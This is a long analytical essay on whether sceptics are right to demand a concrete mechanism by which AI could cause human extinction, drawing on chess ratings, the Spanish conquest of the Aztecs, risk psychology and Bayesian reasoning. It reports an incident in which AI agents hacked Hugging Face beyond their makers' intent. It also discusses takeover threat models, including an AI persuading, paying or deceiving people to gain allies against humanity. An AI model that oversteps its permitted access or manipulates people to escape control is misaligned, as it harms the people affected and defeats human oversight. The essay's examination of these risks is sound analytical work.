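Several prominent people had made similar demands in 2023, soon after ChatGPT made AI a public subject. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, wanted a complete route. He wrote that the causal story from training GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 to the death of "all carbon-based life" had "a few too many gaps" for him to fill in. OpenAI has since released both models without causing human extinction, which is weak evidence about the more capable systems that most worried people have in mind. In February 2026 Aaronson hosted Nate Soares for a talk in Austin about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so he was at least still willing to hear the argument.

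Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, said he had read the pessimists' literature and didn't "see a pathway from AI to extinction". If he meant this literally, he was asking only for one believable route. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said he did not understand how AI posed a risk of extinction and asked whom he should talk to. After listening to people, he found their arguments vague and complained that they amounted to saying it could happen. He had been given possible routes and wanted a reason to think one was likely.

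Marcus told a news agency in June 2023 that the threat of extinction was overblown, but he could picture how AI might lead to disaster. People might use it to manipulate markets, Americans might wrongly blame Russia, and the quarrel might escalate into nuclear war. He doubted only that such a catastrophe would kill everyone, saying "Extinction? I don't know" in Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*.

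Marcus's position on extinction had hardly changed by September 2026. In his first response to Coxon, which Talking Points Memo quotes, he said that Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon but gave a "disconcerting (and plausible)" account of thinking in the labs. Two days after Coxon resigned, Marcus responded to the interview with Anderson Cooper. He accepts that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually, but he argues that even if it wanted to take over and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how this led to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He had never seen anyone do so "with nuance and sophistication". He found the best attempt he knew, by Yudkowsky and Soares, unconvincing, and he thought that people who imagine a war between humans and machines knew nothing about how war works.

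Marcus and Newport are both sceptics, but they need different answers. Evidence that language models were about to become superintelligent would remove much of Newport's doubt but not Marcus's, because Marcus has already granted superintelligence for the sake of argument. So he could consistently keep asking the same question even though AI became far more capable between his two statements.

### A worked example: "no plausible mechanism"

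The economics writer Noah Smith made the demand most directly. In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, Smith (2023) argued that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would not end humanity because "there's actually just no plausible mechanism by which they could bring about that outcome".

The sentence is ambiguous on its own, but the rest of his post shows that he was asking about power. He listed six ways humanity could die fairly quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons and extermination by robots, so he didn't need to be told the physical means. He also allowed that AGI "might indeed kill us all", so motive wasn't the obstacle. But he couldn't see how the LLMs of early 2023, which only produced text, and only when someone asked them to, could bring about anything on his list. One plausible route would have been enough to answer him.

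Several common replies would therefore have missed:

- "An AI wouldn't have to hate us." This explains motive, which Smith had not asked about.
- "It could design a virus." Bioweapons were already on his list. He thought that a chatbot would only tell terrorists what they could find in a determined search of the literature.
- "Nobody knows what goes on inside these systems." That may be alarming, but it doesn't give a chatbot any way to act.
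- "You just can't imagine it." He had imagined it six times.

Some commenters accepted Smith's sentence but disputed its importance. They replied that hardly anyone feared the chatbots of the time, and that LLMs mattered as a milestone on the way to more powerful AI. This was a fair warning to anyone who took the post as reassurance about AI in general.

Another commenter did answer Smith, pointing to research in which a language model had learned to use software tools and asking him to imagine that some of those tools could write and run code. A program that can run code can act as well as talk, which was the link Smith had said was missing.

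Three years later Smith named the same link himself. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), he says he was probably right about the systems of early 2023 but had missed that LLMs could write code, and could come to do so with little human help, which he probably should have foreseen. This gives some support to a narrower form of the imagination thesis than its proponents usually intend, because Smith had failed to imagine a technical ability, not the end of the world.

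The change in his views was also smaller than it looked. In December 2025, Smith still argued in *My thoughts on AI safety* that a superintelligence would probably coexist peacefully with people. In February 2026, he wrote in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026) that humanity's destiny was mostly out of its hands, and readers asked what had changed his mind. He blamed the gloomy tone partly on a bad mood, because his pet rabbit had been ill, and said he had always expected something to supersede humanity one day. But he had become much more worried about a catastrophe that would kill people.

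He most fears that a human terrorist will get an AI to design a set of deadly viruses and hack into laboratories to produce them. He also worries that AI could stop the software that runs farm machinery, leaving people to starve, but this worries him less because people could probably call in another AI to fix it. He thinks a robot takeover is further off, and expects that an AI advanced enough to control the physical world would see peaceful coexistence as a better bet than genocide. So anyone who wants to persuade him that AI systems themselves will turn on humanity now has to explain why they would want to, an explanation that would not have answered his question in 2023.

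## Test the comparison with animals and weapons

People worried about AI often answer all of these questions by saying that nobody asks how a tiger kills before running away from it, or how a gun works before putting their hands up. The argument has no particular author. The short form is easy to dismiss, because people have no need to ask when they already know that tigers bite and guns shoot.

A better version of the comparison uses a woman who has never heard of tigers. She meets one on a forest path and sees it watching her. She can't tell whether it kills with its teeth, its claws or its weight, and she would be foolish to wait and see. She has reason enough to be afraid, because the tiger is much stronger than she is and seems to want something that would be bad for her. A superintelligence with aims of its own would also be much more powerful than people and might want things that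 are bad for them. The argument is that people should therefore fear it too, without first demanding to know how it would harm them.

This version is right that fear can be reasonable without a mechanism, but the woman can see the tiger. She can judge its strength from its size, and its intentions from the way it creeps towards her. Nobody can inspect a superintelligence in this way, and doubters usually question whether one will exist, whether its aims will conflict with ours, or whether it could act on them.

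### One death and eight billion

The comparison also changes the size of the claim. Tigers kill individual people, but nobody says they will wipe out humanity. If somebody did, we would ask how, since only a few thousand tigers live in the wild and most people live far from them. Guns kill many people every year, but anyone who predicted that guns would cause human extinction would also have to explain how. People would demand a mechanism for tigers and guns if the claim were as large as the one about AI, and this is a serious problem for the double-standard thesis.

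Knowing how something kills one person doesn't settle whether it could kill everyone. Broad and Metz write in *AI could possibly end humanity* (2026) that a gallon of anthrax could end human life if "suitably distributed". Scientists understand well how anthrax kills, but distributing it is the hard part. Broad and Metz add that fear of retaliation discourages states from trying it.

Asteroids make a fairer comparison than tigers, because a large asteroid could end humanity. Nobody alive has seen such an impact, yet few people find the idea absurd. They can understand what would happen, and they have heard what an asteroid did to the dinosaurs. Astronomers can also track asteroids, and according to Broad and Metz, NASA puts the risk this century of an impact that would endanger human existence at essentially zero. So people accept an extinction hazard they have never experienced, but they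 have a mechanism, a precedent and measurements to judge it by.

### How well people understand a gun

Supporters of the comparison could reply that people only think they understand guns, and there is good evidence for this. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises experiments from 2002 in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people understand everyday objects. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step caused the next, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

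People's ratings of their understanding fell after they tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one can explain something in more depth than one actually can. Participants overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Researchers have since found the illusion in children and in experts. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) gives the example of someone surprised to find they can't explain how a toilet works.

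A doubter who says "I know how a gun kills people, but nobody can tell me how AI would" may therefore know less about guns than he thinks. If he had to write down how pulling the trigger fires a bullet, he might manage only a few vague details.

But he doesn't need to know more than that. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) distinguishes knowing how to operate a device from knowing how its parts interact. Someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio waves work. Similarly, a man facing a gun knows that pulling the trigger sends a bullet where the barrel points and that bullets tear through bodies, even if he is completely wrong about the spring.

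Most people who ask how AI would kill them want an explanation at this level. They want to know what the system could take control of and what would happen to them next. They already know roughly this much about guns, so asking for it about AI isn't a double standard. The charge fits better against someone who refuses to believe in the danger until engineers can explain a model's inner workings, because he never required a similar explanation of guns.

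The illusion of explanatory depth affects believers too. A woman who is sure that a superintelligence would defeat humanity might rate her understanding of how it would do so at six out of seven, then lower that to three after trying to write out the steps. The drop would show that her confidence should rest on something other than her grasp of the mechanism. She could still be right about the outcome, just as people who can't explain how a zip works are right that it closes.

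### How people learn what is dangerous

People can learn that an animal is dangerous without learning how it does harm. Bang Science's *Fear and Learning in Los Angeles* (2012) describes an experiment by Clark Barrett and James Broesch with children in Los Angeles and children of the Shuar, an indigenous people of the Ecuadorian Amazon. They showed the children 16 photographs of animals such as Tasmanian devils and Komodo dragons and told them each animal's name, whether it ate meat or plants, and whether it was safe or dangerous. Then they shuffled the photographs and asked the children to repeat what they had heard. To separate learning from earlier knowledge, they also asked a control group the same questions without giving them the answers first.

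Shuar children answered 88% of the questions about danger correctly just after the lesson and 83% a week later. For the questions about diet, the figures were 63% and 53%. Each question had two possible answers, so a child who guessed would get about half right. After a week, then, the children remembered almost everything they had learned about danger and almost nothing about diet. The children in Los Angeles performed similarly, even though they had little to fear from wild animals.

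This helps the worried side of the argument, because the children took an adult's word for the danger without seeing an attack or hearing what a Komodo dragon does to its prey. Bang Science attributes the result to an evolved readiness to learn about dangerous animals. That would explain why such different groups of children behaved alike, but another possible reason is that parents everywhere take more trouble to teach children what is dangerous than what animals eat. Further research compared how American and Shuar children learned about animals, foods and artefacts. Both groups learned about danger more readily than about other things, and the difference was largest for animals and smallest for artefacts. That is some evidence for a readiness specific to animals, and it suggests that children need more persuading that a machine is dangerous.

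Experiments with monkeys support the idea of readiness more directly. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka studied laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys that had never encountered a snake. These monkeys became afraid of snakes after watching another monkey react fearfully to one, and *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments* notes that even toy snakes were enough. When Cook and Mineka edited videotapes so that the frightened monkey seemed to be reacting to flowers, the monkeys that watched the tapes did not learn to fear flowers.

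*How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* (2026) reports that monkeys that first saw another monkey behave calmly around snakes later acquired little or no fear from watching a frightened one. Something similar might happen to people who have spent years watching their colleagues use chatbots without coming to harm, and who then hear a researcher say that AI could kill everyone. The comparison is loose, and nobody has run the experiment. The calm can also be informative, since a monkey that sees its companion unharmed beside a snake has learned something true about that snake, though perhaps not about other snakes.

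Children also pick up fears of unfamiliar animals by watching other people. *Effect of Vicarious Fear Learning on Children's Heart Rate Responses* tested this with the quokka, the cuscus and the quoll. The researchers asked children what they believed about each animal before and after the learning session. They also had each child place a toy figure of themselves on a model nature reserve, and measured its distance from a picture of the animal. They recorded the children's heart rates as the children put a hand into a box. Beliefs, avoidance and bodily fear had to be measured separately because they don't always change together.

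Guns are different from tigers in this respect. *Three-year-olds show a bias for spotting snakes in a striking posture* (Jarrett, 2011) describes how researchers in the 1980s taught people to fear pictures of snakes or guns by playing loud noises while showing them the pictures. People learned to fear the snakes much more easily, even though the noises sounded like gunfire.

Yet adults readily believe that guns, electricity and carbon monoxide are dangerous, without much help from instinct. With guns, they have seen in the news what guns can do, and everyone they trust agrees. So even if PauseAI is right that a superintelligence triggers none of our instinctive fears, that can't fully explain why people doubt the risk.

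### What belief in AI extinction can rest on

The demand for a track record of AI extinction is partly unfair, because nobody would survive to compile one. Trial and error is a bad way to learn about anything deadly. *Co-Evolution of Social Learning* describes the alternative as "copy when costly", meaning that animals learn from others when finding out for themselves is difficult or dangerous. Blackbirds, for example, learn to fear a predator from another bird's alarm calls. Extinction would be the worst possible thing to learn about by experience, so it makes no sense to wait for direct experience of it.

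But copying works well because some animal in the group has usually met the predator before, and no human has met a superintelligence.

There are partial precedents for existential risk from AI. People have driven many other species to extinction, often without hostility, because they wanted the land. AI systems have done harmful things their makers didn't intend, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The extinctions show what a more capable species can do to a less capable one, and the AI incidents show how well companies control the systems they have. A doubter can accept both and still wonder whether they apply to machines that don't yet exist.

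Expert testimony is the more promising reason to accept a claim without understanding the mechanism. In a January 2026 post, the blogger rob137 says he doesn't know how penicillin works but trusts the experts who do, even though he thinks experts were wrong about the US food pyramid. He adds that we trust experts partly because they suffer some of the consequences of their mistakes, in reputation, career or conscience.

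A warning about extinction fits this arrangement badly. If reassuring experts are wrong, nobody will be left to hold them accountable, and experts who wrongly predict doom without giving a date may never have to admit their mistake. Coxon at least gave a date, the end of the decade, so people will be able to check the prediction.

Experts also disagree about AI far more than doctors disagree about penicillin. Hubinger, at Anthropic, fears that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Broad and Metz quote Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who thinks "we are very far away" and would worry much more about an escaped virus than an escaped AI. Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, rejects the framing of the debate because it predates the success of modern neural networks. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company and watched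 the community worried about AI develop at Oxford, says too many of its thinkers fit every event into a story they have told for more than a decade.

A layperson can't settle this by counting the famous names on each side. Experts agree about penicillin, and clinical trials can prove them wrong. Expert testimony about AI is good enough to make the danger worth taking seriously, but too divided to justify the confidence people have in a gas fitter.

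Someone who accepts Etzioni's reassurance on his word, but rejects Hubinger's warning because Hubinger hasn't supplied a mechanism, is applying a double standard. So is someone who believes Hubinger on his word but demands that Etzioni prove that AI is safe.

Many doubters distrust the testimony because they have heard so many false alarms. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that people always panic and overreact, but reply that "this doesn't mean that nothing is ever actually dangerous". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that past panics prove AI is harmless, but it doesn't help with deciding which alarms to believe, because the same reply could be used to defend any alarm.

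### Why unfamiliar things often frighten people more

Research on risk mostly finds that new and obscure hazards worry people, which counts against the idea that people can fear only what they can picture or explain. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) places hazards on two dimensions. A hazard scores high on "dread" if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. It scores high on "unknown" if they see it as new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science.

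The psychologist Paul Slovic based this on surveys in which he and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards. In one, experts, students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of a civic club rated thirty activities and technologies on nine characteristics. The four groups gave quite similar ratings. They put nuclear power at or near the bad end of all the characteristics, seeing its risks as involuntary, delayed, unknown, unfamiliar, uncontrollable, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. Hardly any of the laypeople could have explained how a reactor fails, and this didn't reassure them.

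Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* makes the same point about industrial chemicals. People are likely to fear a risk more if it is hard to understand, and more still if it is invisible. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, applied the idea to AI in September 2026. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," he told Broad and Metz. He thought AI caused so much concern because people neither understand it nor feel in control of it.

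Of Slovic's two dimensions, dread is more closely tied to how risky laypeople think something is. Unfamiliarity alone isn't always enough to alarm people. Microwave ovens scored as fairly unknown, but few people dreaded them. A superintelligence that might kill everyone should score high on both dimensions, so Slovic's work suggests that alarm would be widespread. The polls partly support this, since most Americans say they are concerned.

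One possible reason so many people still doubt the risk from AI is that many of them don't believe anyone will build a superintelligence. Slovic's participants were judging things that already existed, such as nuclear power stations, and disagreed only about how safe they were. Strangeness can make a thing more frightening without making it seem more likely to exist. Another possible reason is that people are already familiar with today's AI. Those who use a chatbot to write emails are used to it in the way Hammitt describes, and may judge future AI by the tool they know.

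People have often feared hazards without knowing the mechanism. Londoners fled the plague in 1665 without knowing about bacteria, because they had seen their neighbours die. AI has no comparable record of harm. In 2020, people in Britain set fire to mobile phone masts because they wrongly believed that 5G signals caused covid. They had neither a record of harm nor a workable mechanism.

The dispute over recombinant DNA in the 1970s is closer to the case of AI. Biologists who had learned to move genes between organisms worried about what they might create, and held back from some experiments. The public first praised their responsibility. Then speculation spread, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Some came to vilify the scientists who had raised the alarm. No engineered plague escaped, but laboratories took precautions,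 so we can't be certain the early fears were baseless.

These cases count against the idea that people fear only what they can explain, but they don't show which fears are right. If anything, they suggest that people often stay afraid when the lack of a mechanism should discourage them.

### Chess: predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares give a more precise reply than the tiger example. An amateur who plays the chess program Stockfish can be almost certain that he will lose, even though he can't predict which moves will beat him. If he could predict them, he would play as well as Stockfish does. They argue that people can likewise predict that they would lose to a superintelligence without knowing how.

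In chess, this kind of prediction has a formula behind it. The Elo rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a number based on past results. If a player's rating is *d* points above an opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. When two players have equal ratings, *d* is 0 and each can expect a score of 0.5 per game. At a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the stronger player can expect 1/1.1, or about 0.91. At 800 points, the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Each additional 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so they are 10 to 1 at 400 points and 100 to 1 at 800.

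*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of about 3700, against a human record of 2882, set by Magnus Carlsen. The rating formula predicts results from this 818-point gap, with no need to know any of the moves. Over a hundred games, Carlsen at his best could expect about one point, most likely from two draws. An amateur rated 1500 could expect one point in more than 300,000 games, if the formula still holds for so large a gap.

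So you can sometimes know who will win without knowing how. But in chess the prediction depends on measured ratings, fixed rules and a known goal, which are much harder to find in a conflict between people and AI.

Ratings summarise thousands of games. Even Stockfish's rating needs some care, because engines mostly earn their ratings against other engines, but people have played engines often enough to leave no doubt who is stronger. Nobody has fought a superintelligence for control of the world, so nobody can calculate *d*. Yudkowsky and Soares say that past progress can't show when smarter-than-human AI will arrive because "we don't have a good enough understanding of intelligence for that". If so, we can hardly rate how well humans or an AI would do in such a fight.

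They could reply that they don't need one, because a superintelligence is by definition far more capable than people. Assuming this gap is fair when arguing about what would happen if such a machine existed, but it moves the disagreement to whether anyone will build one and how far mental ability alone decides the outcome. A genius can't beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because the game has too little room for skill. Conflicts between societies leave much more room for skill, but they also depend on factories, fuel and luck.

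The rules of chess are the same for both players, and neither can leave the board. In the real world, a superintelligence might plausibly find moves that we didn't know were possible, which would make our position worse than a chess player's in that respect. But people can also do things that no chess player can, such as switching off the opponent, refusing to play, or bringing in another engine.

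People also start with almost all the resources. They control the power stations, the armies and the chip factories, so a newly built AI might be like a strong chess engine that begins without its queen. An ordinary player may beat such an engine, because extra pieces can make up for a great difference in skill. The Elo formula doesn't account for this advantage, since it assumes that both sides start with equal pieces.

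But a handicap protects weaker players less than they often expect. In November 2020 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best grandmasters, after starting two pawns down. The grandmaster Aman Hambleton reached a rating of about 2100 on Chess.com while deliberately giving up his queen for a pawn in the first few moves of every game. Cohen, in *How To Use AI To Get Better At Chess*, describes how Leela Odds, an engine for handicap games, humiliates people who start from positions that look impossible to lose. Whether people could win a conflict with a superintelligence depends more on how large a material advantage they would need than on the rating gap. The advantage they would need is unknown, and they might give the AI some of what they have.

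Weaknesses can matter too. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* describes positions called fortresses, where one side has more pieces but can't break through. A beginner can see that such a position is a draw, but Stockfish may evaluate it as a win. Stockfish still beats everyone because these positions are rare, and the post concludes that an AI could defeat humanity without being better at everything. This is a good reply to doubters who are reassured by AI systems' silly mistakes. But in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a superhuman Go program that was the favorite by rating. He used a weakness that researchers had found with another program.

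Finally, we know that Stockfish is built to win, which means making us lose, but people disagree about whether a future AI's goals would conflict with ours at all. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would have no reason to fight us won't be persuaded by hearing how badly we would lose. The chess argument works best on someone who already accepts that there would be a contest but wants to know the exact moves before believing we would lose it.

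### The Aztecs and the Spanish

Small groups have sometimes defeated far larger societies by means the losers could hardly have predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people facing a superintelligence to the Aztecs when the Spanish arrived. An Aztec who saw the first ships could not have described a cannon, and might have found it absurd that a few hundred strangers could threaten an empire. But the ships alone were evidence that the strangers could build things his people could not.

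A weapon can obey the laws of physics, as cannons did, and still surprise people who don't know enough physics. This helps answer a common objection that Yudkowsky and Soares list on *We'd Lose*, a page on the book's website. The objection is that they must be imagining impossible technology, since even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. They also call it "a dicey affair" to try to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs.

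The conquest of the Aztecs is a more complicated precedent because the Spanish made up about 1% of their own side, and the two armies may have been roughly equal in size. According to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops, between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, 16 cannons and 13 boats at the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in May 1521. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats.

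Cortés had also come close to losing. The Aztecs besieged his forces in the imperial palace, and he fought his way out of the city at night with heavy losses. He then sheltered in Tlaxcala, whose people had been thinking about rebelling against the Aztecs, and launched a general uprising from there. Some cities stayed loyal to Tenochtitlan, others tried to remain neutral, and a few joined him and later deserted. Meanwhile smallpox killed huge numbers of people on all sides.

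Cortés's allies make the comparison more worrying, because he could exploit local quarrels instead of bringing a large army of his own. An AI that could persuade, pay or deceive people might do the same, which partly answers doubters who can't see how a program without a body could fight anyone. Smallpox weakens the comparison, because the Spanish didn't plan the epidemic and their intelligence played no part in it.

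The comparison also depends on which expeditions people remember. In the year Tenochtitlan fell, Juan Ponce de León tried to found a colony in Florida with ships and firearms much like those of Cortés. The Calusa wounded him and drove his men off, and he died of the wound. To estimate how often a small group with better technology wins, we would have to count the failures too, and few people who use the conquest as a warning do so.

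Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object to this way of arguing. They say Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theoretical arguments, illustrated with long parables and analogies, instead of the evidence readers should expect. The three have a stake in the matter, since by their own account critics say their work will destroy the world. Their complaint is fair if someone uses the Aztecs to prove that AI will defeat us. It is too strong if the example is only meant to refute the claim that a few newcomers could never overcome millions of people, because one real case refutes it.

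The conquest is also better evidence about losing control than about extinction. The Aztec empire fell within about two years of Cortés's landing, but more than a million people in Mexico still speak Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. The Spanish wanted labourers and converts, so they had reasons to keep people alive that an AI might not share.

If an Aztec had refused to worry until somebody described a cannon, nobody around him could have described one. He could have learned much more by asking what the strangers wanted and which of his neighbours might help them. Both questions had answers in 1519, and people who doubt that AI is dangerous can ask the same questions about it.

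## Work out what a missing mechanism is worth as evidence

A threat that nobody can describe may be real, as the Spanish cannons were, or it may not exist. So when someone asks how AI would end humanity and gets no convincing answer, that may be evidence against the danger, and she needs to know how far to lower her estimate.

### What a failed search tells you

A doctor who suspects a broken thigh bone orders an X-ray. If it's clear, she can more or less drop the idea, because X-rays nearly always show such a break. But if she suspects a torn ligament, a clear X-ray is only weak evidence against it, because ligaments barely show up on X-rays. Failing to find something is evidence against it only to the extent that we would expect to find it if it were there.

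Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. Let T mean that the threat is real, and N that people looked for a convincing mechanism and found none. Then

P(T | N) = P(N | T) × P(T) / [P(N | T) × P(T) + P(N | not T) × P(not T)]

P(T) is the prior, the probability someone assigns to the threat before the search, and P(T | N) is the probability she should assign to it after the search has failed. P(N | T) is the chance that the search fails if the threat is real, and P(N | not T) is the chance that it fails if there is no threat.

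Suppose, purely for illustration, that her prior is 10%. She knows that clever people sometimes come up with a convincing mechanism for a threat that doesn't exist, and she puts the chance of that at 5%. So if there is no threat, the search fails 95% of the time. She now has to decide how often people would find the mechanism of a real threat. If she thinks 30% of the time, the search fails 70% of the time even when the threat is real, and

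P(T | N) = 0.70 × 0.10 / (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.070 / 0.925 ≈ 7.6%

If she thinks people would find it 95% of the time, then

P(T | N) = 0.05 × 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.005 / 0.860 ≈ 0.6%

The same failed search removes about a quarter of her estimate in one case and nearly all of it in the other. The rule also gives the probability she should assign if the search succeeds.

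| Chance of finding a real threat's mechanism | Probability if nobody finds one | Probability if somebody does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 40% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 68% |

Many people on both sides would like to use only the column of the table that supports their view. Someone who says that no human could foresee a superintelligence's methods belongs near the top of the table, where neither a missing mechanism nor a persuasive story about killer viruses is a reason to change how much he worries. A sceptic who has come down from 10% to 0.6% because nobody can tell him how it would happen should be willing to go up to 68% if somebody does.

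The result also depends on the prior. A person who starts at 50% and makes the same assumptions ends up at 42% or 5%, instead of 7.6% or 0.6%. So two people can agree on how strong the missing mechanism is as evidence and still disagree about the danger.

### How likely anyone is to find one

Much of the argument about missing mechanisms depends on how likely it is that somebody would have found a convincing one by now if the danger were real. People rarely state this probability.

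If the risk is real, there are still reasons to think the chance that someone would have described the mechanism by now is low. It might depend on science that nobody has done yet, and the system that would use it doesn't exist. On the other hand, people worried about AI have been thinking about the risk for more than twenty years and have a strong incentive to publish a convincing account. If the mechanism involves viruses or computer networks, many specialists already know how those work.

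The chance also depends on which of the four questions about "how" we want answered. In 1900 nobody could have described an atomic bomb, but anyone could have explained why one country might want to destroy another's cities. A superintelligence's weapons may be as hard to foresee as the bomb was. Its motives should be easier to foresee, since they would come from how people train AI systems, which researchers can study now. Being unable to explain why an AI would turn on people should therefore lower the estimate more than being unable to name the weapon.

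The harder people have looked for a mechanism, the stronger the evidence when they don't find one. Someone who has only asked two colleagues over lunch learns almost nothing if neither can describe one. Gary Marcus has followed the field for years, so his failure to find a serious account is stronger evidence.

Believers may also keep a mechanism to themselves. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, told the podcast hosts Pierson and Gibert (*#18 David Thorstad*) that he had asked for a detailed argument that a pandemic could end humanity. People told him that the details would be an "information hazard", meaning that publishing them might help someone cause the disaster. He asked a senior figure why they didn't tell the CIA, and got no response. If believers do keep such details secret, outsiders should expect to hear nothing even when the threat is real, so the silence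 shouldn't reassure them much. But they also can't count a mechanism they have never seen as evidence for the threat.

Failing to find a mechanism is also evidence only against the kind of mechanism people looked for. The scientist Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and so wrongly dismiss all existential risk from AI. He thinks the underlying danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including those who want to build dangerous technologies. If someone can't see why an AI would rebel, that isn't evidence that a terrorist wouldn't misuse one.

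### Handwashing, continental drift and card-guessing

People who think doubters ask too much often mention Ignaz Semmelweis, who worked in the 1840s at a Vienna hospital with two maternity clinics. In 1846, about 11% of mothers died, mostly of childbed fever, in the clinic where doctors and medical students delivered babies, compared with under 3% in the clinic staffed by midwives. The following March, his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same changes as the dead women's. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying something from the corpses to the mothers. He made the doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and within weeks the death rate in their clinic fell from 12% to about 2%.

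Many doctors still rejected Semmelweis's explanation. Carl Levy, an obstetrician in Copenhagen, doubted that enough infectious matter could lodge around a student's fingernails to kill a patient. He was asking for a mechanism, which was sensible given the medical knowledge of the time. Semmelweis also hurt his own case by insulting his critics and taking until 1861 to publish a full account. But germ theory hardly existed in 1847, so nobody was likely to find the true mechanism even though there was one. Doctors should therefore have given the missing mechanism very little weight and the fall in deaths a great deal.

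Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. Their coastlines fitted together, and the same fossils and rock formations existed on both sides of the Atlantic. He suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides had moved the continents, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak.

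Jeffreys was right about the forces but wrong to reject drift, because his calculation ruled out only one mechanism. Around 1930 Arthur Holmes suggested a better one, currents in the hot rock beneath the crust, but most geologists remained unconvinced. They accepted drift in the 1960s, after magnetic patterns in the seabed showed new crust spreading out from mid-ocean ridges. The historian Naomi Oreskes points out that geologists had accepted the ice ages without agreeing on what caused them, so the lack of a mechanism can't fully explain why they rejected Wegener.

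The lack of a mechanism was a sound reason to doubt extrasensory perception. From the 1930s, Joseph Banks Rhine at Duke University reported that some people could guess hidden cards more often than expected by chance. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In one, people guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid an erotic picture and were right 53% of the time, although the computer chose the curtain only after they had guessed. Physicists have a good understanding of the forces that could carry a signal from a card to a brain, and their instruments are far more sensitive than any known sense organ. If card-guessers were picking up such a signal, somebody would probably have found it. Bem's result would even require the future to affect the past. Other psychologists repeated his experiments and mostly found no effect.

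So the objection that nobody could explain the mechanism was weak against Semmelweis and strong against Bem, because the two cases differed in how likely anyone was to find a mechanism and in how good the other evidence was.

AI extinction doesn't closely resemble either case. Doubters can't dismiss it for requiring new physics, as Bem's result would. But Semmelweis could point to mothers who had stopped dying, and Wegener to fossils on both sides of an ocean. They lacked an explanation for something they had observed. Nobody has observed an AI extinction, so people who worry about it can't claim Semmelweis's vindication for themselves.

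### What medicine asks for

In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician who had helped show that smoking causes lung cancer, listed nine things to consider before deciding that an exposure causes a disease. They include the strength of the association, whether different researchers find it, whether the exposure comes first, and plausibility, meaning whether biologists can see how the cause might work. Hill thought plausibility helped, but wrote that "this is a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", because what seems plausible depends on the biology of the day.

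In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing that one thing causes another normally takes both statistics showing that the cause makes a difference and evidence of a mechanism connecting it to the effect. Philosophers now call this the Russo–Williamson thesis. Both kinds of evidence are needed because the statistics may reflect a hidden third factor, and a mechanism may be too weak to matter, or something else in the body may cancel it out.

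Critics such as Jeremy Howick reply that doctors have rightly accepted treatments because of trial results, without knowing how the treatments worked, and that plausible mechanisms have misled doctors. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers later ran a large trial, patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

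Defenders of the thesis answer that it requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, which is much less than a full description of one. Semmelweis had a fair amount of such evidence, because Kolletschka had died of what looked like the mothers' disease after a cut from an autopsy knife. A doubter who asks for a mechanism for AI extinction could likewise ask for good reason to think one exists, without insisting on every step.

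Nobody can meet the Russo–Williamson standard for AI extinction, since there can be no statistics on it. But the standard is for establishing a causal claim, and most people who worry about AI only want others to take the probability of extinction seriously. A doctor can't establish from a single blurred scan that a patient has a tumour, but she would be negligent to send him home without further tests.

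### When theory has to do most of the work

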